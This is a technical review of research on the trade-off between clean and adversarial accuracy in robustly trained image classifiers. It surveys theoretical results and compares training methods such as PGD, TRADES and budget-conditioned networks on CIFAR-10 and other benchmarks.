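Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The reliable feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95 percent. Each weak feature varies randomly around $\eta y$ with a standard deviation of 1. Because $\eta$ is small, a single weak feature carries almost no information, but averaging many of them removes most of the noise. With $d$ = 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ = 0.03, the average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99 percent of the time. A classifier that only has to be accurate on clean inputs should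 therefore rely on the weak features.

An attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can push every weak feature towards the wrong class. Their average then lies 0.03 on the wrong side of zero, and a classifier that uses it is right less than 1 percent of the time. The same attack barely changes the reliable feature, whose two values are 2 apart. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95 percent accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

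No combination of the features does much better. Theorem 2.1 states that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

whenever the budget is at least $2\eta$. To see why, take an attacked input from class +1 whose reliable feature is right. Its reliable feature points to +1, while its weak features look like those of class −1. A clean input from class −1 looks the same when its reliable feature happens to be wrong. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so if it gets the attacked input right, it gets the clean one wrong. With $p$ = 0.95, the attacked case is 19 times as common as the clean one, so each point of clean error buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy:

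| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy | Highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19% | 118% |
| 96% | 76% | 172% |
| 95% | 95% | 190% |

The classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. The trade-off in this task is proven, yet all three sums are above 100 percent.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for slightly larger values of $\eta$, an ordinary linear classifier has over 99 percent clean accuracy but under 1 percent adversarial accuracy, while adversarial training produces a linear classifier with accuracy $p$ on both clean and adversarial examples.

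They looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated features, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to those below a certain threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they supplied only the well-correlated features, and adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. So the mechanism operates on real images, at least in linear classifiers, but the theorem's limit applies only to the constructed data.

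### Are real classes far enough apart?

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example, a striped line. The classifier that follows the stripes has 100 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy, and makes only boundary errors. The one that always gives the same label scores 50 percent on both and makes only natural errors. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that a classifier whose answer never changes within the perturbation budget must give the same answer along the whole line, because the allowed regions around neighbouring inputs overlap.

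Both constructions put inputs from different classes within the attack's reach of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four image datasets. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, as a fraction of the pixel range:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images | Usual budget |
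|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differs by about 54 levels in at least one colour value, so an attack that can change each image's colour values by up to 8 levels can't make them identical. The SVHN figure for training images excludes three duplicate or very noisy examples, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

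If every possible image of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible image of another, a perfect classifier exists for budgets up to $r$. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the input closer to its own class than to any other, so the classification doesn't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that image classification has no intrinsic trade-off. This argument doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the weak features follow normal distributions, which have no outer limits.

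This argument doesn't show that a robust and accurate classifier can be learned. An $\ell_\infty$ distance depends only on the colour value that differs most, so almost any two photographs are far apart, including two of the same class. Apart from near-duplicates, CIFAR-10 images with different labels would be well separated even if the labels were random. A perfect robust classifier would exist for those random labels too, but nobody could learn it from a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may exist, and an accurate one may be easy to learn, even when a robust one can't be learned. Constructing the perfect classifier also requires knowing every possible image of each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets.

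### Too little data

Adversarially trained networks can still fit their training images, but they generalize less well, so most of the loss in clean accuracy appears on new images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, switching from ordinary to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 100.00 to 99.84 percent on training images and from 93.81 to 83.51 percent on test images.

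Raghunathan and colleagues show how this can happen even when a perfect solution exists. In their example, inputs lie on a line, mostly at whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase. An attack can shift an input slightly away from a whole number, but this doesn't change the correct output, so the true function is both accurate and robust.

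With only a few training points, ordinary training fits a straight line through them. The line is nearly right at all whole numbers, including the ones missing from the training data. Adversarial training has to keep the output flat around each training point, so it learns steps and gets the missing numbers wrong. Once the training data include all the whole numbers, the difference disappears, and adversarial training eventually has the lower error.

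*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a second example, using linear regression with noiseless labels. Suppose that each input has three values, the true output is the first plus the third, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit this input, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If training also includes a perturbed input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (½, ½, 1).

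The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the inputs have uncorrelated values with mean zero, and the second value has more than three times the variance of the first, adding the perturbed input raises the average squared error on clean inputs, even though its label is correct. The error can't rise this way once there is enough data for the training inputs to determine all the weights.

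Evidence from real datasets conflicts on how more data affects the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They extrapolate that it would eventually vanish. That is a long extrapolation, since the loss is still 7.9 points with the full training set (see the figures at the start of this section).

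Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit faded, and the adversarially trained networks ended up with lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. Adversarial training teaches a network that small perturbations shouldn't change an image's class, which is useful when the network has few images to learn from.

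Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST, especially with small training sets. But in their runs, the adversarially trained and ordinary networks reached equal clean accuracy as the data grew, which they attribute to a better choice of initial weights. The staircase example suggests why the effect on clean accuracy depends on the dataset. If all the steps have the same height, the robust solution is a flat line, and adversarial training helps at every sample size. It hurts clean accuracy only when the robust solution is more complicated than the ordinary one.

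Atypical images may account for part of the drop in clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports that some of the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong were mislabelled, but others were correctly labelled and atypical of their class. Test sets contain similar atypical images, and a network that hasn't memorised the atypical training images will probably miss some of them. This can't be the full explanation, because Yang and colleagues' network lost 10 points of clean test accuracy while getting almost no clean training images wrong.

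### Too simple a model

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) suggests that the trade-off comes from the limited range of classifiers that training considers. In the paper's first example, each input is a long list of +1s and −1s, and each value matches the label with probability 0.51. With 100,000 values, the sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum almost always matches the label.

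An attack may change each value by up to ½, which can shift the sum by 50,000 and reverse the answer. Every linear classifier is vulnerable in this way. Among those that add up a chosen subset of the values, Nakkiran proves a trade-off for some constant $\gamma$ that doesn't depend on the number of values:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

Summing more values makes the classifier more accurate on clean inputs but easier to attack. A slightly more complex classifier avoids this trade-off by rounding each value to +1 or −1 before summing. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so this classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

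Rounding works only because these inputs have two possible values. In Nakkiran's second example, which has no such shortcut, the label is a function of the input that takes exponentially long to compute, but the input also contains a faint copy of the label. An ordinary classifier can use this copy, but an attack can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran admits that such an extreme function is unlikely to occur in nature.

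The MNIST results of Yang and colleagues show what a shortage of capacity looks like in practice. They trained a small and a larger network with TRADES, the two-term loss of Zhang and colleagues, putting a high weight on robustness:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy on training images, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.20% | 97.54% | 97.50% |
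| Larger | 99.51% | 99.59% | 99.61% |

The small network lost 1.7 points and the larger one lost nothing. The small network couldn't fully fit its training images, as one would expect if it was too simple. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks do fit their training images, and Raghunathan and colleagues argue from this that capacity isn't the problem there. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since a network can memorise its training images and still be unable to represent a rule that is robust on new ones.

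### Does the definition create the conflict?

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the trade-off to the loss that adversarial training minimises. Let $p(y|x)$ be the true probability of each label for an input $x$, let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the network's prediction, and let $D$ measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. The usual robust error is

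$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x),\; p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where $B(x)$ contains the allowed versions of $x$. This error is lowest when the prediction for every version $x'$ matches the true probabilities at the original $x$. If the true probabilities change within the budget, a model that knows them exactly still has a positive robust error, and training moves the network away from them. Pang and colleagues propose to compare the prediction with the true probabilities at the same point:

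$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x'),\; p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Under this definition, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), the most accurate model is also the most robust. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training samples, a network trained to minimize SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained to minimize the usual error did not.

The redefinition removes the conflict partly by no longer counting some successful attacks as errors. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input looks like a clean input from the wrong class, so its true label probabilities favour that class. A classifier that follows these probabilities is perfect under SCORE, but it assigns the original label to less than 1 percent of attacked inputs. Dropping the labels from the definition would be worse. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded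 due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always predicts the same class would then count as perfectly consistent.

For photographs, the choice of definition probably matters less. Pang and colleagues prove that when $D$ is a proper distance, the two errors differ by at most a constant $C$, which is the largest change that a perturbation within the budget can make to the true label probabilities, averaged over inputs. They can't compute $C$ for real data, and they expect it to be larger for more complex datasets. But a perturbation that people hardly notice should rarely change which label is right or how certain it is. If $C$ is close to zero at 8/255, the definition can explain only a small part of the lost clean accuracy.

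### Two theorems from 2026

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described also appears in newer models. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified transformer that receives a set of clean labelled examples together with an input to classify. It learns each new task from those examples without changing its weights. The two classes in each task are clouds of normally distributed points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best weights for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy are then

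$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu \qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Adding $\tau$ reduces the weight of features that have a small mean but vary little, which are useful on clean inputs and easy to attack.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The clean weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on the second feature. With $\tau$ = 1, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.51, the robust weights are 0.5 and 0.1. Switching to them lowers clean accuracy from 92 to 85 percent and raises robust accuracy from 1 to 69 percent.

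If the two sets of weights point in the same direction, adversarial training doesn't lower clean accuracy. Kumano proves that it otherwise does, even with unlimited tasks and examples, so more data can't remove the trade-off. The proof applies only to these overlapping clouds.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4 to 67.0 percent on Tiny ImageNet and from 78.0 to 74.6 percent on Caltech-256. The Caltech-256 drop is smaller than the standard deviation of almost 4 points between runs. Because the networks were trained on finite data, the experiments can't show whether the drop would persist with unlimited data, as it does in the theorem.

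Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reach a more optimistic result by allowing any classifier. They compare the best robust classifier with the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at each point and so has the highest possible clean accuracy. They measure geometric accuracy by the greatest distance between the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class. With unlimited data, this distance is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or to $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. The theorem assumes two classes whose probabilities vary continuously and cross at a definite rate at the boundary.

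As the budget shrinks, the robust boundary therefore returns to the clean one. The classes are almost equally likely for inputs between the two boundaries, so putting those inputs on the wrong side lowers clean accuracy only slightly. But the result guarantees little for images of realistic size. In the smooth case, the constant in front of $\varepsilon$ typically grows in proportion to the number of input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, and multiplying that by an $\varepsilon$ of 0.031 gives about 95, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound doesn't restrict where the boundary can be.

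The finite-data version of the theorem requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ samples for inputs with $d$ values. For CIFAR-10 that is more than $10^{6900}$ images, while the training set has 50,000. This many samples is sufficient for the proof, but training may need far fewer. The theorem also assumes that both classes can occur everywhere in the input space, which is the opposite of the separation that Yang and colleagues measured.

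### Which results carry over to photographs?

None of the proofs that clean accuracy must fall applies to photographs. They assume that the classes form stripes as narrow as the perturbation budget, that the classes overlap, or that the classifier is linear. The proofs that accuracy and robustness are compatible have the same weakness, because they assume completely separated classes, unlimited data, or a classifier that nobody knows how to train.

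Human vision is the best evidence that an image classifier can be both robust and accurate. Nakkiran, and Raghunathan and colleagues, both point out that people recognise images well and hardly notice adversarial perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use brittle features that people ignore. If they are right, a classifier could be as robust as a person and still be less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network. Settling this would require knowing how much of an ordinary network's accuracy on new images depends on brittle features.

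In measurements on real images, adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, it reduced clean accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes improved it. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls mainly because the network generalizes less well to new images, which makes limited data a more likely cause than limited capacity. Better training might therefore reduce the loss, but as of October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

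## Which training choices shift the balance between the two accuracies?

A network is on the Pareto frontier if no other available network is better on one accuracy and at least as good on the other. The frontier forms a curve on a plot of clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy. Some training choices only move a network along this curve, exchanging one accuracy for the other, while others move it beyond the curve by raising one accuracy without lowering the other. A new method that gains a point of clean accuracy and loses a point of adversarial accuracy may not be a real improvement, because the old method might have done the same with a different setting.

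### The training budget and the loss weight

The simplest setting to change is the perturbation budget in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training, changing only the budget, and tested each under PGD-20:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 1/255 | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 |
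|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 43.10% |

With a test budget of 8/255, all five networks are on the frontier, but larger training budgets give up more clean accuracy for each point of adversarial accuracy gained. Raising the training budget from 0 to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 20.5 points. Raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points and raises adversarial accuracy by only 6.5. With a test budget of 1/255, the networks trained at 2/255 and above are worse on both accuracies than the one trained at 1/255, so the frontier depends on the test budget.

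Drawing the training budget at random from the same five values gave 87.59 percent clean accuracy and 39.21 percent adversarial accuracy at 8/255. This is about one percentage point above a straight line between the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255, so mixing budgets mostly trades one accuracy for the other.

Another setting is the weight on the adversarial loss. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, write the mixed loss as

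$$w\,L_{\text{adv}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $w = 0$ is ordinary training and $w = 1$ is training on perturbed images only. The two losses compete when their gradients pull the weights in different directions. At a budget of zero the gradients are identical, and Xue and colleagues prove that an upper bound on their conflict grows with the square of the budget.

### The TRADES objective

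TRADES, the two-term loss of Zhang and colleagues, weights a different quantity:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of versions of $x$ within the budget, and $\beta$ is the weight on robustness (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper). The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image and targets natural error. For the second term, an attack searches for the version $x'$ whose output differs most from the clean image's. Reducing this difference pushes the decision boundary away from the image, which targets boundary error.

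The second term doesn't contain the label. If the network classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, this term rewards it for classifying the perturbed versions as dogs too, and only the first term corrects the mistake. Plain PGD training compares the network's prediction for the perturbed image with the label, so a single term has to reduce both kinds of error.

The two terms come from the split of robust error into natural and boundary error. Error counts change in jumps and give training no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace them with a smooth loss $\phi$. For two classes, where the sign of the score $f(x)$ is the prediction, they prove that

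$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(\beta f(x) f(x')\big)$$

Stars mark the lowest achievable values, $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average smooth loss on clean inputs, and $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into excess error. When the perturbation flips the prediction, $f(x)f(x')$ is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1, so the last term is at least as large as the boundary error. The paper also proves that no better bound of this form holds for every data distribution. It extends the objective to ten classes by analogy.

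The attack inside TRADES can't start from the clean image, because the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images is zero there, and so is its gradient. The attack instead starts by adding a tiny random change to the image, then takes PGD steps (ten on CIFAR-10).

Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small network for MNIST. Part of the CIFAR-10 sweep appeared earlier, and MNIST makes a useful contrast:

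| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 6 points of adversarial accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.7 points for each point lost. On MNIST, raising $\beta$ across the whole range tested lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

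The values of $\beta$ don't transfer well between papers. Hou and Liu report 91.49 percent clean accuracy and 3.31 percent under PGD-20 for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES at a setting of 0.2, compared with 89.56 and 37.71 percent in the table. They either define the setting differently or train the model differently.

TRADES also moved the frontier in its original comparison. A Wide ResNet trained with $\beta = 1$ had 88.64 percent clean accuracy and 49.14 percent accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30 and 47.04 percent for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Later results are less favourable. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES and with plain PGD training, then tested them with AutoAttack. TRADES had 79.67 percent clean accuracy and 47.62 percent adversarial accuracy, while plain PGD training had 82.92 and 46.74 percent. Clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower with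 TRADES and adversarial accuracy only 0.9 points higher, which looks like a move along the frontier. Hou and Liu also cite earlier work in which plain adversarial training reached comparable trade-offs just by changing its budget.

### A different budget for each image

A method called MMA adapts the training budget for each image to increase that image's distance from the decision boundary. In a comparison on CIFAR-100 that Wang and colleagues compiled from several papers, a ResNet-18 trained with MMA has 60.60 percent clean accuracy and 18.40 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own plain PGD network has 56.56 and 25.02 percent, so MMA's clean accuracy is 4.0 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.6 points lower.

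Wang and colleagues looked for images on which they could shrink the perturbation budget without losing robustness. They separated out boundary samples, which the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Then they retrained with weaker perturbations on one group at a time. Weakening them on boundary samples barely changed adversarial accuracy, and keeping a small perturbation there helped clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other images greatly reduced adversarial accuracy. This fits Lee and Chung's finding that a network learns little of general use from images it can't classify robustly.

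The Robust Alignment method therefore trains boundary samples with a tenth of the budget. It also adds a consistency term. The algorithm makes two augmented copies of an image (by random cropping, for example), attacks both, and blends the results. The term penalises any difference between the network's prediction for this blend and its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

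### Larger networks and more data

Using a larger network is one of the more reliable ways to raise both accuracies. These are the results of Wang and colleagues for plain PGD training, with the same attack and data in each row:

| Dataset | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
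| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 59.95% | 27.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% | 17.07% | 47.79% | 20.00% |

Size helps most clearly within one family of networks. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* adversarially trained two transformers of about 85 million weights each on CIFAR-10, after ordinary training on ImageNet. ViT-B reached 85.04 percent clean accuracy and 41.16 percent under AutoAttack, while Swin-B reached 72.00 and 35.92 percent. The ResNet-18 in the table above, with about 11 million weights, has higher adversarial accuracy than both, though the training recipes differ.

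More data could help because robustness is harder than clean accuracy to learn from a small sample. The extra images don't need human labels. TRADES can use unlabelled images directly in its second term, and other methods label them with an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues study a simplified problem in which each class is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. They prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ can close a gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error.

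*Sparse Fine-Tuning* credits earlier work on unlabelled data with improving the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, but extra data doesn't always improve it. In the noisy run of Rice and colleagues with 500,000 extra images, the best checkpoint had 3.0 points more adversarial accuracy but 3.3 points less clean accuracy than the best one from their main CIFAR-10 run. Images from diffusion models have given more consistent gains in robustness.

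The strongest results mentioned so far under AutoAttack at the usual kind of budget are 73.71 percent on CIFAR-10, with 93.68 percent clean accuracy, and 62.12 percent on ImageNet, with 78.80 percent clean accuracy. Both come from much larger training efforts than the ResNet-18 experiments, and newer models may have passed them. The CIFAR-10 model is 10.8 points ahead of the plain ResNet-18 above on clean images and 27.0 points ahead under AutoAttack, while the new training methods described below typically gain about a point.

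### Recent methods that aim to raise both

Xue and colleagues change how training combines the two gradients. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean images, $g_a$ the gradient on perturbed images, and $\varphi$ the cosine of the angle between them. When $\varphi$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\gamma$, training updates the weights with

$$g^* = g_a + \frac{\lVert g_a\rVert\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2} - \varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\lVert g_c\rVert\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; g_c$$

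This adds just enough of the clean gradient for the cosine between $g^*$ and $g_c$ to equal $\gamma$. Suppose the gradients have equal length and $\gamma$ is 0.8. The weight on the clean gradient is 0.65 at $\varphi = 0.5$ and 1.33 at $\varphi = 0$, where the conflict is worse. When $\varphi$ is above $\gamma$, training uses the clean gradient alone.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, start from a measurement. In a PGD-trained network, the class scores changed less under attack for images that the attack broke than for images that withstood it. They conclude that training makes the scores of the broken images too constant and leaves the decision boundary too close to them. (The measurement has a simpler possible explanation, which is that images near the boundary need only a small change in score to cross it.)

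To fix this, they add a penalty that encourages the scores to change steadily between the clean image $x$ and the perturbed image $x'$. The penalty is zero when the scores at the midpoint equal the average of the scores at the two ends. For example, if the correct class leads by 4 at $x$ and by 1 at $x'$, it should lead by 2.5 at the midpoint.

Hou and Liu give the network the attack budget as an extra input. A small added module converts the budget into a scale and a shift for the network's internal features, so one set of weights can behave like several networks. During training, they draw a budget from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, give it to the network, and attack with that same budget.

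The reported results for a ResNet-18 are 93.85 percent clean accuracy and 45.16 percent under PGD-20 at 8/255, against 84.07 and 43.10 for plain PGD training. The clean figure was measured with the budget input set to 0 and the adversarial figure with it set to 8/255, but a user who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked must choose one setting. With the input at 0, adversarial accuracy is 11.68 percent. With it at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44 percent, so the network still beats plain training by 3.37 points on clean images and 2.06 points under PGD-20.

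*Sparse Fine-Tuning* starts from an ordinary pretrained network, finds the roughly 5 percent of weights with the largest gradients on perturbed images, and updates only those. The method is mainly meant to save memory, but the paper also reports a case in which both accuracies rise under PGD-20.

### Has any method broken the trade-off?

A weak attack can hide the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested two Wide ResNets, one trained with $\beta = 1$ and the other with $\beta = 6$. The $\beta = 1$ model had higher clean accuracy (88.64 percent against 84.92) and also higher adversarial accuracy under the C&W attack (84.03 percent against 81.24). Under the stronger PGD-20 attack, the $\beta = 6$ model had higher adversarial accuracy (56.61 percent against 49.14).

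A fair test therefore uses the same data, network and strong attack for the method and its baseline. Each row below meets that standard, using CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255. MART is a training method that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Method and baseline | Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier scores, added to plain PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% |
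| Steadier scores, added to TRADES | ResNet-18 | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% |
| Steadier scores, added to MART | ResNet-18 | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% |
| Robust Alignment, against plain PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| Robust Alignment, against plain PGD | Wide ResNet | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| Budget as input (set to 8/255), against plain PGD | ResNet-18 | 84.07% → 87.44% | 31.29% → 25.28% |
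| Sparse updates with TRADES, against updating all weights | ViT-B | 86.24% → 87.00% | 41.38% → 41.04% |

Both accuracies rise in three of the seven rows, and in all three the baseline is plain PGD training. The gains of Robust Alignment on ResNet-18 are several times the uncertainty of the three-run averages, so they are probably real. On the Wide ResNet, the clean gain of 0.05 points is noise, but adversarial accuracy still rises by 0.8 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

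However, plain PGD training is a weak baseline. Consistency-AT, an older method that makes predictions agree across augmented copies of an input, reached 83.42 percent clean accuracy and 47.72 percent accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18. Robust Alignment beats it by only 0.27 points on clean accuracy and 0.22 points under AutoAttack, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe that averages the weights over training. On a PreActResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09 to 82.76 percent and adversarial accuracy from 50.72 to 51.65 percent. PGD training with weight averaging alone had higher clean accuracy than this combination, at 83.50 percent, but lower adversarial accuracy, at 49.89 percent.

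Summary rows can also hide a trade-off between the two accuracies. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues list improvements in both accuracies by taking the better of two variants in each column. The clean accuracy of 87.54 percent comes from one variant, and the adversarial accuracy of 52.10 percent comes from the other, which has only 82.80 percent clean accuracy.

The network that takes the budget as an input beats plain training by 2.1 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 6.0 points under AutoAttack. On a Wide ResNet, it trails by 13.0 points (24.47 against 37.51 percent). Hou and Liu nevertheless write that their network matches or beats the best baseline at every budget under all three of their attacks. Their baseline is also weak, since its 31.29 percent under AutoAttack is 15 points below what Wang and colleagues got from plain PGD training on the same architecture.

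Xue and colleagues report by far the largest gains. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises from 82.39 to 86.59 percent, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rises from 47.03 to 74.42 percent. There is good reason to doubt the 74.42 percent figure, because accuracy falls only to 70.33 percent when the perturbation budget quadruples to 32/255. AutoPGD, a stronger version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, lowers accuracy to 63.01 percent at 8/255 and 44.55 percent at 32/255. Even 63.01 percent would be remarkable for such a small network, so the result needs to be confirmed with the full AutoAttack suite before it counts as a better tradeoff between the two accuracies.

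### A worked case: training more often on clean images

When Hou and Liu draw a training budget, they can make a budget of zero more likely than the others. With four non-zero budgets, the probability of a clean image is $M/(M+4)$, where $M$ is a setting they varied from 1 to 4. They report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the attack and the budget input matched to each test:

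| $M$ | Share of clean training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, adversarial | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 2 | 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 3 | 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 4 | 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Increasing $M$ from 1 to 2 raises the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its adversarial accuracy by 1.4. On the larger Wide ResNet, the same change trades one for the other, raising clean accuracy by 0.4 points and lowering adversarial accuracy by 1.6.

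Among the ResNet-18 networks, $M = 3$ has the highest clean and adversarial accuracy, so it is the only one on their frontier. Among the Wide ResNets, $M = 2$ beats $M = 3$ on both accuracies, and all the networks except $M = 3$ are on the frontier. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, but the Wide ResNets' adversarial accuracy falls with each increase in $M$, by 4.6 points in total.

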